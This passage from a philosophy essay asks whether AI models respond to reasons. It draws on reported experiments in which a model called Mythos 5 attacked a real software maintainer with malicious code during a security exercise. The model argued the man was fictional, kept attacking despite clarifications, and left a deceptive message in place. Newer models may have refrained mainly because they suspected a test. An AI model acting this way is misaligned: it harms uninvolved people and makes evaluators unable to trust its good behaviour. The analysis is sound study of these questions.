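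After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary under a heading that included "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the answers suggest that Mythos 5 was receptive to reasons, but the attacks suggest that it failed to react to them. If so, it resembles Anton, who sees that his tenant's suffering is a strong reason to leave the heating on but never acts on such reasons.

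The resemblance is weaker than it seems. Viktor gives other people's suffering no weight, but he could also state a fact such as "This would harm a real person" or report a rule such as "This is out of scope." To count as receptive, the model would have to treat the harm as a reason against the attack, and correctly answering a factual question doesn't show that it does.

Not all the clarifications were moral. One was that nothing in the simulated network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. Somebody who cared only about winning the exercise would then have given up. Viktor is ruthless, but he would have turned the heating back on if he had learned that he could not legally raise the rent. Mythos 5 carried on despite noting that the attack was both harmful and useless, so its failure was not simply indifference to other people. In this respect it looks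 more like the compulsive rescuer, who attempts the rescue whatever the reasons are.

But the edited summary still listed the attack among the planned next steps, so the model's notes recommended the attack in one place and undermined it in another. Following the plan may have been the easiest way to deal with this conflict. A person returning to such notes after a long break might also act on the to-do list and skim the rest. This could explain why a plain order worked so much better than 16 facts. The summary already included the facts that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so the main thing the new section added was an instruction.

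The order also shows that the attack could be stopped, since Mythos 5 refrained in 22 of the 25 replays that included it. This satisfies clause 4 if the order was a sufficient reason and the model refrained for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza could then apply their claim that reactivity is all of a piece and conclude that the same mechanism was able to react to the harm. The argument about Fred's fire already depended heavily on this claim, and the argument here depends on it even more, because language models are trained to follow instructions and obeying an order is therefore weak evidence of a general power to act on reasons.

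Attacking in 25 of 25 replays doesn't show that the model would never refrain. A model that refrained 11% of the time would attack in every replay in about one in 18 sets of 25 (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.054). No finite number of replays can rule out the single success that clause 4 requires. The experiment is therefore more informative for a theory based on the share of scenarios, or on how near the closest response is, than for Fischer and Ravizza's.

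### Excuses that all point one way

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no and gave reasons. They identified 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to have a solution, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

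These researchers conducted something close to the interview that Fischer and Ravizza imagined. The model's story made the attack intelligible, since attacking a fictional person in a game is fine, but the story was not grounded in reality. A buyer who thought that sums above $5.5 million were imaginary would fail the interview in the same way.

The errors also went in only one direction, as the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

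Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers used the summary with all 16 clarifications and interrupted the attack after every turn to ask Mythos 5 about the maintainer. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. It hadn't learned anything that would justify the change. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions and judged that in 18 of the 25 runs they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found no evidence either way in six runs and some evidence for a link in one.

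Razvan, the jealous husband, also became more confident in his mistaken belief the longer he looked at the evidence. Heering excuses him, partly because he had no warning of his blind spot. A man who talks himself into believing that a wallet on the pavement has no owner gets less sympathy, because his wish for the money explains the belief. Which man Mythos 5 resembles depends on whether anything in it functions like that wish. Järviniemi and colleagues think the "motivations" probably concern finishing assigned tasks, but they say this is difficult to analyse.

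On either view, ignorance is a doubtful excuse for Mythos 5. Adam's ignorance did not depend on what he wanted to do, and he would have dropped his question if someone had told him it would hurt. The summary gave Mythos 5 that information in several ways, but the attacks continued.

### Answering and acting

The argument that Mythos 5 was receptive but not reactive to reasons combines evidence from runs in which the model answered a question with evidence from runs in which it pursued a task. Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to one mechanism at a time, so the evidence can be combined only if the same mechanism operated in both kinds of run.

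The mechanism was not obviously the same in both cases, even though the summary was the same and the trained network was held fixed in a way that a person's brain cannot be. The network is a poor candidate for the mechanism because it produces everything the model does, from sonnets to tax advice. Treating it as the mechanism is like calling every human mechanism "practical reasoning", a description that did not distinguish the captain from the compulsive rescuer.

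Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a reason to treat the model's answering and acting as the work of separate mechanisms. The training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They don't have the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. If they are right, we can describe the cause of the difference between answering and acting without first making a judgment about responsibility. That is an advantage over the human cases, where people seem to call a compulsion a separate mechanism because they already think it excuses the person.

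The answers to the repeated questions are evidence against a complete separation between answering and attacking. If answering were a separate mechanism, fifty turns of attacking should not have affected it, yet the answers drifted towards whatever would justify the attack. The influence seems to have run mostly from the task to the answers.

The reasoning that models write down as they work is better evidence about the process that carried out the attack. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of each model's attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one attack, for instance, Opus 5 wrote that it should take the risk to real people into account, and listed evidence for and against the maintainer being part of the exercise. It investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and went ahead. Here the model considers harm as a reason against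 the attack during the task itself, which is much closer to receptivity than answering a question in a separate run.

Some models even showed signs of reactivity. They dropped a plan to attack one target after reasoning about the harm, but later attacked the maintainer anyway. Tony is similar, since he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her but can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you. The likeness may be superficial, because the models may have concluded later that the maintainer was fictional, whereas Tony knows that you are real and that the slap will hurt.

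Written reasoning may also misrepresent what produced an action, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, and so may people's accounts of their own motives. But a large proportion of every model's attacks contained no mention of real-world harm, and it would be generous to assume that all of these models took the harm into account without writing it down.

So the evidence for receptivity within the task is patchy, and for Mythos 5 the clearest evidence comes from outside the task. If the mechanism is the model pursuing a long task, we can be fairly confident that it rarely reacts to this harm. It is less clear whether it recognises the harm and overrides it, or explains it away before giving it any weight.

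### Newer models and signs of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the July attack was specific to one situation. Each exercise described earlier failed attempts to solve the problem and gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. When a model didn't go through with the attack, they classified the main reasons that appeared in its reasoning.

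| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
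| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models at the bottom have the same record, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, such as the difficulty of setting up an account, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside the rules. One is like a thief who finds the door locked, and the other is like a passer-by who leaves the coat because it belongs to somebody. A test with fewer obstacles might separate them. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs.)

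Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than either of its two predecessors. Newer models therefore do not consistently behave better.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may not be a response to the harm, because these models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of the exercises. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) in 45% of its answers. The later Anthropic models did so considerably more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement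 to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

Viktor would have left the heating on if an inspector had been coming that week. He would have had a fairly sensible reason, but one unrelated to the tenant's comfort. Similarly, a model that behaves well when it detects a test is reacting to a reason, so it might satisfy clause 4. But its good behavior is no evidence of the receptivity to moral reasons that clause 3 requires.

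Suspecting that one's conduct is being tested is different from suspecting that the surroundings are fake. If the surroundings are fake, the attack hurts nobody, which removes the main moral reason against it. In 89% of its exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it was right. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat a person it took to be real. For the same reason, the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July replays.

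By the time the replays began, Mythos 5 had already posted a message meant to trick the maintainer into running harmful code. Models that stopped attacking typically left such earlier actions in place, which makes it harder to believe that concern for the maintainer explains their restraint. A person who realised halfway through that a stranger would get hurt would probably take the message down or warn the maintainer. Perhaps these models took leaving the maintainer alone to include leaving the message alone. Or perhaps they stopped because of a rule about what they should do next, which doesn't require caring what happens to the maintainer.

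### Separating a reason from what comes with it

If a model refuses after a morally relevant fact is added, that doesn't show it refused *for* that reason. It may have responded to the addition's length, position or tone, or it may have refused anyway, since the same model can respond differently to identical text. An irrelevant addition of the same length, in the same place, would serve as a control. Järviniemi and colleagues describe no such control. Its absence matters little for Mythos 5, whose attack rate didn't change, but it would matter for any model that attacked less as more clarifications were added.

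The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers run each of three models 200 times with each of four summaries and record how often it refuses to attack.

| Addition to the summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The maintainer is a real person with no part in the exercise | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| The maintainer's project has a new version number | 14% | 33% | 12% |
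| Researchers will review how the model behaved | 15% | 35% | 75% |

The models are indistinguishable in the first two rows. The third row shows that Model B refuses more often after almost any addition, so whether the maintainer is real makes a difference of only one percentage point. For Model A, the difference is 34 − 14 = 20 points. With 200 runs per summary, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 runs per summary, it would be about 23 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. Groups of 25, as in the AISI replays, are large enough to detect a drop from 25 attacks to 3 but not a moderate change.

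Model C's results are harder to interpret. It responds to the news about the maintainer and not to the version number, which is encouraging, but it responds far more strongly to the hint that somebody is watching. The news may itself suggest a test, since ordinary notes seldom mention that a person is real. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could keep the hint and remove the harm by adding that the maintainer works for the exercise and has agreed to the attack. A model that responds to the harm would then have little reason to refuse. If Model C still refuses about 75% of the time, it was probably responding to the observer.

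None of this would work on a model that already refuses nearly every time, because its refusal rate could hardly rise. The researchers would have to start from a summary that makes the model more likely to attack, or remove facts that count against the attack and see whether the model refuses less often.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to several models, varying the wording so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no", so their advice could reverse when only the wording changed. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

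These biases could easily be mistaken for moral sensitivity, because a model that leans towards saying no and doing nothing will refuse many harmful requests, along with many harmless ones. The biases don't fully explain the AISI replays, where the models answered *yes* when asked whether the attack would harm a real person. But the wording of the question affected those results too. When the researchers asked about harm, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

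The two questions are similar enough that the answers should usually agree. A model that answers that the attack would harm a real person, but doubts that the maintainer is real, should be able to identify the victim. There may be a good answer, since other people could be using the software. If there isn't, the model's recognition of the harm depends on how somebody asks about it, which is the kind of irregularity clause 2 is supposed to detect.

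### Are the outputs guided by reasons?

So far the replays have served as evidence about which reasons a model responds to. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't respond to reasons at all. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it may give different answers to the same question. Keshet thinks this only looks like choosing among alternatives, because randomness doesn't make an outcome anybody's doing.

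This is right about randomness. If a model attacks in 15 of 25 identical runs, the other ten don't show it exercising self-control. But reasons-responsiveness depends on whether the *probability* of attacking changes when the reasons change, and for the right reasons. Model A's refusals are partly due to chance in every row of the table, but it is still more sensitive than Model B to whether the maintainer is real. People may be similar. Ruth stops for strangers in nine out of ten similar situations, and we wouldn't conclude from the tenth that her stopping has nothing to do with their needs.

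Keshet's main argument, which doesn't depend on sampling, is that responsibility requires an agent who can commit to a course of action. Such an agent must be able to take actions as its own, which raises the same issues about ownership and first-person thought as the self-driving car. It must also have intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks that a language model's outputs are likewise about the world only because people interpret them that way, since the model learned statistical relations among words and has no independent contact with what they stand for.

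In Keshet's view, even models that reason before they answer don't weigh explanations as competing reasons. They may generate several explanations and keep the one that scores highest for frequency or consistency. Keshet cites Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study as further evidence that models don't reliably follow human-like moral reasoning.

The description of reasoning models fits some methods better than others. Opus 5 wasn't counting votes among finished answers when it listed evidence for and against the idea that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The list did come from statistical patterns, as Keshet would reply, but that doesn't show that nothing in the process amounted to weighing evidence, just as describing a judge's brain in terms of firing cells doesn't show that the judge never considered the case. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and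 so needs to explain why this kind of process can't provide one.

Keshet argues that models learn regularities of language instead of meanings because they are trained to predict the next token in text that people wrote. This leaves out much of how developers make agents. They also let models attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, which connects the model's outputs to results as well as to other words. That connection may not be enough for meaning, but it makes the comparison with a thermometer, or with Block's table of stored conversations, less convincing than it would be for a system that had only imitated text.

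Motivated reasoning may also be what went wrong in July. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right about it, training rewarded conclusions for being useful rather than true, and the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer fictional weren't what led it to attack. That would support Keshet's view of this episode but not the general claim, because people rationalise too. We don't infer from a man's excuses about a wallet that reasons never guide him, since we think he could have followed the evidence.

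*Against Coercion*, a paper from November 2026, argues instead that current models show some responsiveness to reasons. The word "some" makes this position easier to defend. Mythos 5 nearly always stopped when its notes contained an instruction to stop, and Opus 5 at least considered the risk to real people before explaining it away. If responsiveness means only that behaviour varies with the presence of reasons, the replays support the claim. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also requires that the pattern make sense and include moral reasons. The evidence for the first requirement is mixed, and there is little evidence for the second.

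More testing could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers could add the 16 clarifications one at a time to see whether the moral ones have any effect that the practical ones lack. They could remove the attack from the planned next steps to find out whether Mythos 5 was indifferent to the facts or just following its notes. The dispute about Anthropic's later models could also narrow if researchers found a way to vary the signs of a test without changing the harm. That will be difficult because a capable model may treat a carefully controlled scenario as a sign that it is being tested.

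Testing can show that a model's answers predict its conduct badly, but it can't settle what counts as a mechanism, and so whether the model has one mechanism with weak reactivity or two, only one of which recognises the harm. No number of replays could refute Keshet either. A model that refused exactly when an attack would hurt someone, and never because of the wording or an observer, would pass every test in this section, but Keshet would still hold that the text it produces means nothing to it. Keshet would then have to explain how a system with no grasp of harm could track it so precisely in situations nobody had prepared it for. Mythos 5 doesn't yet create that difficulty, because it didn't track the harm.
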